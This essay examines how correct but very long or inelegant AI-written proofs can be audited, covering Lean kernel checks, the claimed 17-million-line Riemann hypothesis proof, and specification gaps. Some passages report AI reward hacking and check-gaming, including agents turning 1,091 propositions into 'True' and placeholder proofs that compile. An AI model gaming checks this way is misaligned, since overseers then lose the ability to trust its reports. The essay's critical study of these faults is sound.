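# When correct machine reasoning is too long or inelegant for human experts to audit

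## What makes correct work hard to check

Artificial intelligence systems now write correct mathematical proofs, computer programs and scientific analyses that human experts cannot check in a reasonable time. Some of this work is very long, and some repeats itself or takes an approach no specialist would have chosen. Mathematicians and scientists have always relied on readers to catch mistakes, and the people who oversee AI systems rely on them too.

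An audit is a check by a person who could find a flaw if there were one, so trusting a result is not an audit, even when the trust is well founded. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that its author found by directing a group of AI agents. Agents repeatedly looked for flaws in the argument, and a collaborator ran two more passes with a different model. Nobody has yet rederived all the long local arguments line by line, so the author still warns readers that these passes "do not replace such a human audit".

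People often do not have time for audits like that. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran coding agents for a few weeks on optimisation theory and several physical sciences, and got 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. At three working days per item, an estimate they think is probably too low, one person would need about 160 working days to review it all.

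### What a reader wants to know

A reader may want to know whether a result is true, whether a particular argument proves it, or why it is true. The history of the four colour theorem shows that these are different questions. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. The theorem is true, but his argument was flawed, and Percy Heawood pointed out the gap only eleven years later. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved the theorem with a computer's help. Decades later, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas still called the result "not yet fully understood".

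Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that an explanation adds a causal narrative, in which the reader can see which steps are most important, which are new and which are routine. They think this also makes a proof sturdier. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear, someone can probably repair a local mistake.

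Opinions differ on whether checking a proof should include understanding it. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that reading a machine-checked proof to understand it is worthwhile, but they class it as "learning, not review". Weatherall and Wolfson, by contrast, argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, takes an intermediate position and recommends that physicists question both the formal statement and enough of the key steps to see how a machine-made proof works.

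Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, sharply separate checking a proof from understanding it. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems written mostly by people. Once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the formal statement follows. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks run this way on the 17-million-line machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which passed them a day after its release. Acceptance doesn't explain why the statement is true, and it leaves open the specification gap, the distance between what a machine check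 establishes and what people meant to establish.

### Length, inelegance and unfamiliar structure

The most obvious obstacle is length. In 2016 a computer settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. It proved that no such colouring exists, with a certificate that takes up about 200 terabytes. A person could follow any single step. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) estimate that a person could read about a thousand elementary inference steps an hour, at a generous pace. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, expands to hundreds of millions of such steps. Reading even one hundred million at that pace would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years.

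Inelegant reasoning contains repetition, detours or needless steps. For example, one can prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n by working out its last digit for each of the ten possible last digits of n. All ten results are even, which proves the claim. But there is a shorter proof: n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is always even. Each extra calculation in the longer proof could contain an error, and the reader has to work through it before finding out that it was unnecessary.

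Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, finds that AI writing often dwells on trivial points and rushes through, or even obscures, the novel part of the argument. This is worse than padding, because the novel part is where an auditor most needs help. Formal proofs written by AI can also be harder to read than they need to be, and Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that they leave more room for compression than human-written ones.

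A short proof can also baffle people. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which William McCune settled by computer in 1996. The proof filled half a page but relied on substitutions so odd that mathematicians had missed them for sixty years.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for unfamiliar structure by having three language models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, they gave the models only the statement and the earlier material they could cite. They then compared the citations with those in the classic English translation. About 40% of the citations in the proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in the human text. The proofs were also longer, averaging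 568 words against 314.

Proposition 5.18, a small example, states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof cites none of them and goes back to the definition of equal ratios: for any whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc stands in the same relation to nd. A direct argument from that definition compares m(a + b) with nb. If n is greater than m, this amounts to comparing ma with (n − m)b, which the definition already covers. Otherwise m(a + b) is always larger. The same holds for c and d, so the two comparisons always agree. The argument is sound, but knowing Euclid's proof barely helps a reader check it.

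Some of the difference in citations comes from Euclid's habit of leaving definitions uncited, but the models still cited more distant results when Li and colleagues counted only theorems. Li and colleagues did not test human readers, so any extra reading effort is inferred from the structure of the proofs.

Even a short text can be hard to check if it is unfamiliar, as shown by ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the proofs were 379 times larger than the formal statements. Since Lean checks the proofs, people needed to read only the statements. The disputed statement was 223 lines long, which someone with the right expertise could read in an afternoon. But the statements contained 218 custom definitions instead of Mathlib's existing ones, and a reader has to compare each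 of these with its standard meaning. Very few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to do that.

### A simple model of an audit

The numbers in this model are illustrative. A reader has 100 hours and needs half an hour per page, so the reader gets through 200 pages. The text contains one flaw, equally likely to be on any page, and the reader notices a flaw on a page read with probability 0.8. With H hours available, c hours needed per page, L pages and detection probability d, the chance of finding the flaw is

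P = d × min(1, H / (cL)).

This gives 80% for a 200-page text. With a 2,000-page text, the reader sees only a tenth of the pages, so the chance falls to 8%. Reading all 2,000 pages would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the text is correct when the text is long, because the reader is more likely to miss a flaw. Suppose the reader initially thinks the text is as likely to contain one flaw as none, and would catch a flaw with probability P. After a clean audit, the chance that the text still contains a flaw is (1 − P) / (2 − P), which rises as P falls.

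| Text | Pages read | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pages | 200 | 80% | 17% |
| 2,000 pages | 200 | 8% | 48% |
| 200 pages, unfamiliar: one hour per page, detection probability 0.4 | 100 | 20% | 44% |
| 2,000 pages, with the flaw known to be among 400 marked pages | 200 | 40% | 38% |

Inelegance mostly acts through L. Unfamiliar structure raises c and lowers d, so a 200-page text can be nearly as hard to clear as one ten times longer. Ten readers who split the 2,000 pages would get back to 80% with ten times the work, but only if each flaw is visible on its own page. All ten would probably miss a contradiction between page 40 and page 1,700.

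The last row depends on knowing where to look. Tao observes that human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and that readers learn from these where to slow down. Heavy AI polishing can remove these traces. Klowden and Tao add that referees of very long papers already rely on a general sense of whether an argument "smells" right, because checking every line takes too much work. That sense is a poorer guide to AI-written mathematics, which can look flawless and still contain an elementary mistake.

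### Why training does not favour the reader

Much of this follows from how developers train models to reason. In outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and receives a reward when the final result is correct. How the reasoning reads makes no difference to the reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an influential account of the method. For each question the model under training, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts, and the training program scored each attempt against the others:

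advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A clear solution and a confusing one with the same right answer both get +1.73, so training encourages both equally. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek added a separate reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

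Developers have good reasons to reward outcomes anyway. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a model cannot easily cheat a trustworthy check of the final answer. The usual alternative is to score each intermediate step with another learned model. That scoring model may be biased, and the model in training may learn to fool it.

A model with no reason to write clearly may still do so, because it starts with habits learned from human text. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to those habits under outcome-based training. They removed the answer from a small model's reasoning and asked a second model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two guesses agreed. After training, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks, but it reliably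 rose on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, but separate experiments have found that human checkers also make more mistakes on solutions from models trained only for correctness.

Yu and colleagues studied the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working, before its final answer. The work product is the proof, program or analysis that the model hands over, and it can be far shorter. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) to produce a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Someone auditing that proof needs only the 166 pages, because its correctness depends on what is in them. But when the work product is only a number, the chain of thought may be the only argument for it. And if a developer rewards a model equally for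 any proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, the model isn't rewarded for making the work product readable either.

### The four colour theorem and surveyability

Mathematicians ran into many of these difficulties in 1976 with Appel and Haken's proof. The proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest one. It then lists small arrangements of countries, called configurations. The list is unavoidable, meaning that every map of the relevant kind must contain at least one configuration from it. Each configuration is also reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. That map would therefore have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it, so no such map exists.

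Kempe had tried to prove the four color theorem with four configurations. Appel and Haken needed 1,482, and about 1,200 hours of computer time. A person could check the argument for unavoidability in a couple of months, but nobody could check the reductions by hand. The journal's referees worked through the unavoidability argument using Appel and Haken's complete notes and ran an independent program to check the reductions.

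The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can check it. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable and formalizable. The four colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but nobody could verify its calculations in a lifetime. A computer does them instead, and confidence in its results rests on empirical facts about machines. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, and that accepting it meant changing the concept of proof.

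Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, and that an argument remains the same kind of thing even if nobody can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker held that calculation always has an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it, so using a computer had not changed this. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that such knowledge is partly empirical, but pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

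Later events supported Prawitz's view on reliability. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the part of the proof that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they corrected it. In the mid-2000s Georges Gonthier verified the four colour theorem with the proof assistant Coq.

Tymoczko used the word "survey" both for taking in a proof at a glance and for checking it step by step, which caused some of the confusion. Secco and Pereira borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp that the steps together are enough. No person can survey the four colour proof locally, but its overall plan is easy to grasp, because an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would clearly prove the theorem. A long AI-written proof may not be surveyable even globally, and Tao notes that AI-written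 mathematics frequently lacks the high-level overview that would let readers grasp its plan.

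## The view that a machine check is enough

Some mathematicians and computer scientists think a proof that no human can check is still acceptable if a small, trusted program has checked every step. On this view, people need to read only the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and it doesn't matter how long or ugly the proof is.

The case for this view is strong. Mathematicians already take most of the theorems they cite on trust, because nobody has time to verify them all. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". A machine check replaces trust in authors and referees with trust in a program that anyone can run again. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support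 of science. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he led, took about 20 years of human work, while AI systems now do comparable jobs in days.

Ordinary papers also still contain mistakes that a machine check would catch. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

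The argument is stronger when an AI system wrote the proof, because the reader can't rely on a colleague's reputation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends checks that work against both.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean a proof is an expression, and the statement it proves is the expression's type, much as the number 7 has the type "whole number". A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Given such a function f and a proof p of P, the expression f(p) is a proof of Q. Before accepting f(p), the kernel confirms that p is a proof of P, and it checks every other piece of the expression in the same way. A long proof may have millions of pieces, but the kernel can check each one mechanically, without judgement.

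Hardly anyone writes these expressions by hand. Authors write short commands, and a larger part of Lean, the front end, turns them into full expressions. Mistakes in the front end don't endanger the result, because the kernel checks the front end's output.

A Lean file can also run code on the computer that compiles it, and malicious code might interfere with the check. Lean can therefore export the finished definitions, statements and proof expressions to a file that contains nothing to run. Other programs can then check that file independently. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes a command that exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine. The command can run four kernels besides the official one.

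Extra kernels are useful because any one of them may have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeated arithmetic on whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an older version of the independent checker nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs, both since fixed. Multiplying two checkers' error rates therefore gives too optimistic an estimate when something is searching for bugs. If each checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their failures were unrelated, that estimate would be one in a million.

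Two of the newer kernels come with proofs about themselves. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof of its consistency under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. A faulty compiler could still introduce errors into the running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on that older program. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

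The last tool, comparator, takes a "challenge" file, which people write and vet and which holds only the statement, and a "solution" file, which holds the proof. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a theorem passes only if it proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only axioms from a permitted list and is accepted by the kernel. The usual list has three axioms, which let a proof treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as the same object. A reader who uses comparator can ignore the solution file.

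### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2, and this limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge and Claude also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

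Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was a Lean archive of 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code had no comments. Alpöge acknowledged that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The note hints at the method. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. In passages quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that ideas from a simpler setting led him and Claude to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry one kind of highly symmetric function to another. Claude suggested a chain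 of length √X for a sum over primes of length X. A specialist can learn something from this description, but it isn't enough to check the proof.

### Certification in a day

Eight days before the release, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and is the proof valid rather than the product of a kernel bug? On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on all four criteria.

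The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input. The statement was older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

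Compiling the code took a powerful computer. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory because his own ran out. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported successful builds that produced the same raw export, so someone who suspects a faulty or compromised computer would have to suspect all of their computers.

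To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both showed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Maier reports that the copy of Mathlib used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out an altered definition of ζ.

Several kernels then checked the proof. Rubinstein ran nanoda over the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only the three standard axioms. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the raw export, but Maier writes that this kernel's full run over the export was still in progress on the morning of 22 November. By then Lean's own checker had accepted every module separately, so the discrepancy concerns one of several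 overlapping checks.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, also written with Claude. Rubinstein ran the complete comparator procedure on it, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. The statements were identical, so nobody had to reconsider what the theorems meant, but a reader who had been following the first proof line by line would have had to start again.

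De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion.

### How long is the written proof?

In his note, Alpöge wrote that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and unfit to post. A few days later he wrote on X that the number was a joke. In posts quoted in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he explains that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", and bets that most of the material is unnecessary. His wording leaves it unclear whether a padded draft of that length ever existed. At 68 lines a page, 17 million lines of code would fill 250,000 pages.

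Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages but doesn't quote Alpöge in support. Alpöge himself gave only the 250,000 figure, which he later withdrew, so the 60,000 is best treated as a reporter's figure. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof is a separate document that he wrote with AI models as a study aid, and it leaves the main inequality unproved.

Even at the lower figure, a human audit is impractical. At half an hour per page, 60,000 pages take 30,000 hours, or 15 working years of 2,000 hours each. The reader in the simple model of an audit has 100 hours, enough to read one page in every 300. If the text contains one flaw, the reader's chance of finding it is 0.8/300, or about 0.27%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw before the audit would still think there was a 49.9% chance if the reader found none.

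The kernels, however, checked every step. The view that a machine check is enough is therefore very strong here if the question is only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many mathematicians who accept the result would still call the work unfinished until someone can explain it.

### Where the statement goes wrong

The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually favourable case, because its statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already studied. The specification gap is often much wider. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader must check to know what the formal theorem states. The definitions come from an AI-written library, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones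 carefully.

Some mistakes in a statement come to light because they make it impossible to prove. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem stated as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. The dangerous mistakes are the ones that make a statement easier to prove. In Axiom's case, a definition that left out a real simple group would make the classification false, so a proof is evidence against that error. But a definition that included too many groups would only weaken the theorem, and the proof could still succeed.

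Lean's conventions can weaken a statement too. *ProofVMM* (2026) explains that Lean functions return default values outside their usual domain. For example, the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that some natural number no greater than 5 has a property, and writes that the least number with the property is at most 5. If no number has the property, the least one defaults to 0, so the formal statement is true even though the intended claim is false.

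A statement can also be true because its conditions contradict each other. "If x is greater than 3 and less than 2, then x is 17" holds for every x, because no x meets the conditions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. The formal version of an entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof found that two of the hypotheses could never both be true. The project now replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably conflict. The test misses conflicting hypotheses when the proof takes a longer route that doesn't use the contradiction.

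Even careful people make mistakes in formal statements quite often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems that a team formalised by hand and reviewed. Claude and GPT models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Contributors to a separate collection of 3,604 formal statements had merged 511 corrections by October 2026.

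Sometimes the Lean statement is accurate but is of a lesser theorem than the paper's main one. Buzzard discusses 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

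### Code that compiles without proving the theorem

Other faults lie in the code rather than in the statement. In Lean, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof. *SorryDB* (2026) notes that a file containing "sorry" compiles without an error, so a successful build does not show that the proof is complete. However, Lean records the placeholder as an extra axiom. The procedure in *LLM2Cert* (2026) lists the axioms behind every compiled proof and rejects any proof that relies on this one.

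*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a larger failure, from a project in which AI agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean. The first audit of the whole project found that the main file imported none of the translated modules, so what looked like a full build had compiled only one file. It also found 1,091 propositions that had become "True", which can be proved in one step. The team restored the original propositions before relying on any further checks.

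Counting accepted theorems isn't a reliable way to judge progress either. *ProofVMM* describes a contribution of 21 auxiliary theorems to a proof-sharing platform. The kernel had accepted all of them, but none was a step towards the main target, which remained unproved.

The four criteria catch these faults to very different degrees:

| Fault | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of a proof | The comparison, through its list of permitted axioms |
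| Build that skips most of the files | The comparison, because the required theorem is missing |
| Many accepted lemmas but no proof of the target | The comparison |
| Bug in one kernel | The other kernels, unless the proof also gets past them |
| Propositions replaced by "True" | The comparison, if the vetted file has the real propositions |
| Lean code for a lesser theorem | A person who reads the statement beside the paper |
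| Contradictory hypotheses | A person who reads the statement, sometimes with help from an automatic test |
| Private definitions with a non-standard meaning | A person who reads the definitions |
| Written proof that differs from the Lean proof | None of the four |

The comparison is only as reliable as the vetted file. For Lech's conjecture, the file that OpenAI supplied for comparison contained the corollary, so comparator could have approved the proof without revealing the difference.

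The fault in the last row arises when AI changes the argument of a written proof while translating it into Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be correct, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument works. This fault could not arise in the Riemann proof because it had no written version.

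### Who reads the statement

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can close the specification gap completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check whether that version was faithful. Eventually a person has to judge what the symbols mean. They add that people used to make this judgement in the course of following a proof, because nobody can follow a proof without understanding its objects. When a machine checks the proof, nobody has to follow it, so people no longer make that judgement along the way.

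Their example is OpenAI's release of ten results in August 2026, in which the statements make up about 0.25 per cent of the Lean code by file size. Those statements contain 218 private definitions, with three in the statement about multicolour Ramsey numbers and 40 in the one about the closest vector problem, which is important in cryptography. The 40 include versions of Turing machines and of NP, a basic class of computational problems. If this version of NP differs from the standard one, the theorem is about something else. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents rather than human experts had checked the statements.

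One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups and the algebras built from them. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the construction fail one of the conjecture's conditions. The dispute was still unsettled four weeks later, which Kallel and El Louadi take as a sign that machine certificates don't resolve such disputes. But they also report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups meet it, and the critic's objection fails. There could still be a real mismatch in the statement's other private definitions, and checking them takes a specialist in the field who also reads Lean.

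Software can make the specialist's work easier. The AI audits of the *Annals* statements found errors that human reviewers had missed, although people still had to decide whether each finding was right. Software can also try to refute a suspicious statement. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a formal proof in geometry that takes published results as assumptions. If one of those assumptions were false as written in Lean, the main theorems could be provable only because of that error. An AI agent spent several hours trying to refute the assumptions, or to derive from them a result stronger than anyone believed possible. The audit found two faulty assumptions. One was a mistranslation, and the other was a faithful copy of a published statement that was itself wrong.

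A formal theorem can also be tested by what follows from it. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n),

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality, and that the combined result passed a full comparator run. A reader who is unsure whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly can read Robin's inequality instead, which needs little more than divisors and logarithms. If a slip in the definition had made the formal Riemann hypothesis trivially true, it would be very surprising for such a precise fact about divisors to follow from it.

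## The view that work nobody can explain is unfinished

Four months before the Riemann proof appeared, Terence Tao of UCLA argued in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that a correct proof can still be unfinished. He published the lecture as an essay in August 2026. He proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear and correct expert-level talk on it, and he considers a proof that people can't explain properly "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

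### From open problem to textbook

Tao starts from the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible. That goal alone rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of false proofs of famous conjectures. So solvers must also verify their work. But AI can produce a long, verified proof that even the people who prompted it don't understand, so the goal has to include a clear explanation. Other mathematicians must then accept the result and build it into their own work, because an explanation achieves little if nobody absorbs it. Finally, someone has to put the important results into textbooks, in their natural generality and with links to neighbouring results. Tao calls this canonicalization, and considers it the slowest and most valuable of the five steps and the one where AI can help least.

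In the past, somebody who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique and understand it, and could then teach it. Mathematicians could therefore reward solutions and expect the rest to follow. Tao expects this to fail when AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake, and he cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Success at the first two steps can leave less time for the others. To use made-up numbers, suppose the specialists in a field write 100 proofs a year, and have time to referee 100 and work 20 into textbooks. If AI raises the supply to 1,000 verified proofs a year, the specialists still referee 100, and the other 900 join a queue. If sorting through the queue takes half the time they used to spend on textbooks, they can work only 10 proofs a year into textbooks.

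OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts looks like the start of such a queue. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were still unverified when OpenAI released them. Tao had already seen this on a smaller scale at a website that collects Erdős problems, a famous set of open questions. The site held dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

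He proposes giving less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and textbooks. He would let journals use AI to filter out badly prepared submissions, but not to replace human referees. He also points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking, so AI developers benefit from the last step too.

### How correct theorems emptied a field

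Tao borrows his standard of success from William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared these people to beginners who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that the list isn't what they wanted.

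Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers as pages divide a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay away from the subject and graduate students had stopped choosing it, though plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and his own belief that people mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent explanatory notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them.

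This is one man's recollection of one field, but it directly supports Tao's fear. People left the field even though the theorems were correct and their author understood them. An AI system that releases hundreds of hard-to-read results could discourage people in many fields at once.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was defending his own work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he never fully published the proof of a major theorem. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. The warning is fair, because a reader without his intuition may need every written detail.

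Thurston didn't oppose formal proof, and he expected proof software to become part of mathematicians' normal working environment. But he thought mathematics owed its reliability mainly to people thinking critically about ideas. He wrote that people are quite good at sensing where an argument is weak but poor at checking formal steps. Lean's kernel now does that checking.

### Proof as a social process

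The idea that a proof needs readers also has roots in computer science. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against formal verification of software by contrasting it with mathematics. They called a proof a message, which a mathematician explains to a colleague, circulates as a draft and sends to referees. Readers who believe it then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other fields. Each of these steps can expose a mistake, and a theorem that survives them becomes more credible. In their view, nobody reads a formal verification, so it goes through none of these steps, and people can only believe it blindly or reject it.

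One of their examples now supports the opposite conclusion. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had published contradictory results, both based on long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group later supported the Americans with another proof. A proof checker's kernel could have rejected the faulty calculation without the third group's work.

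De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic checker would never report "VERIFIED" for a complex real program. They were wrong, since people have now verified a full C compiler. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied to them in a *Letter to the Editor*, later commented that they made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about program verification. Their account of how mathematicians absorb a theorem doesn't depend on their prediction about automatic checkers.

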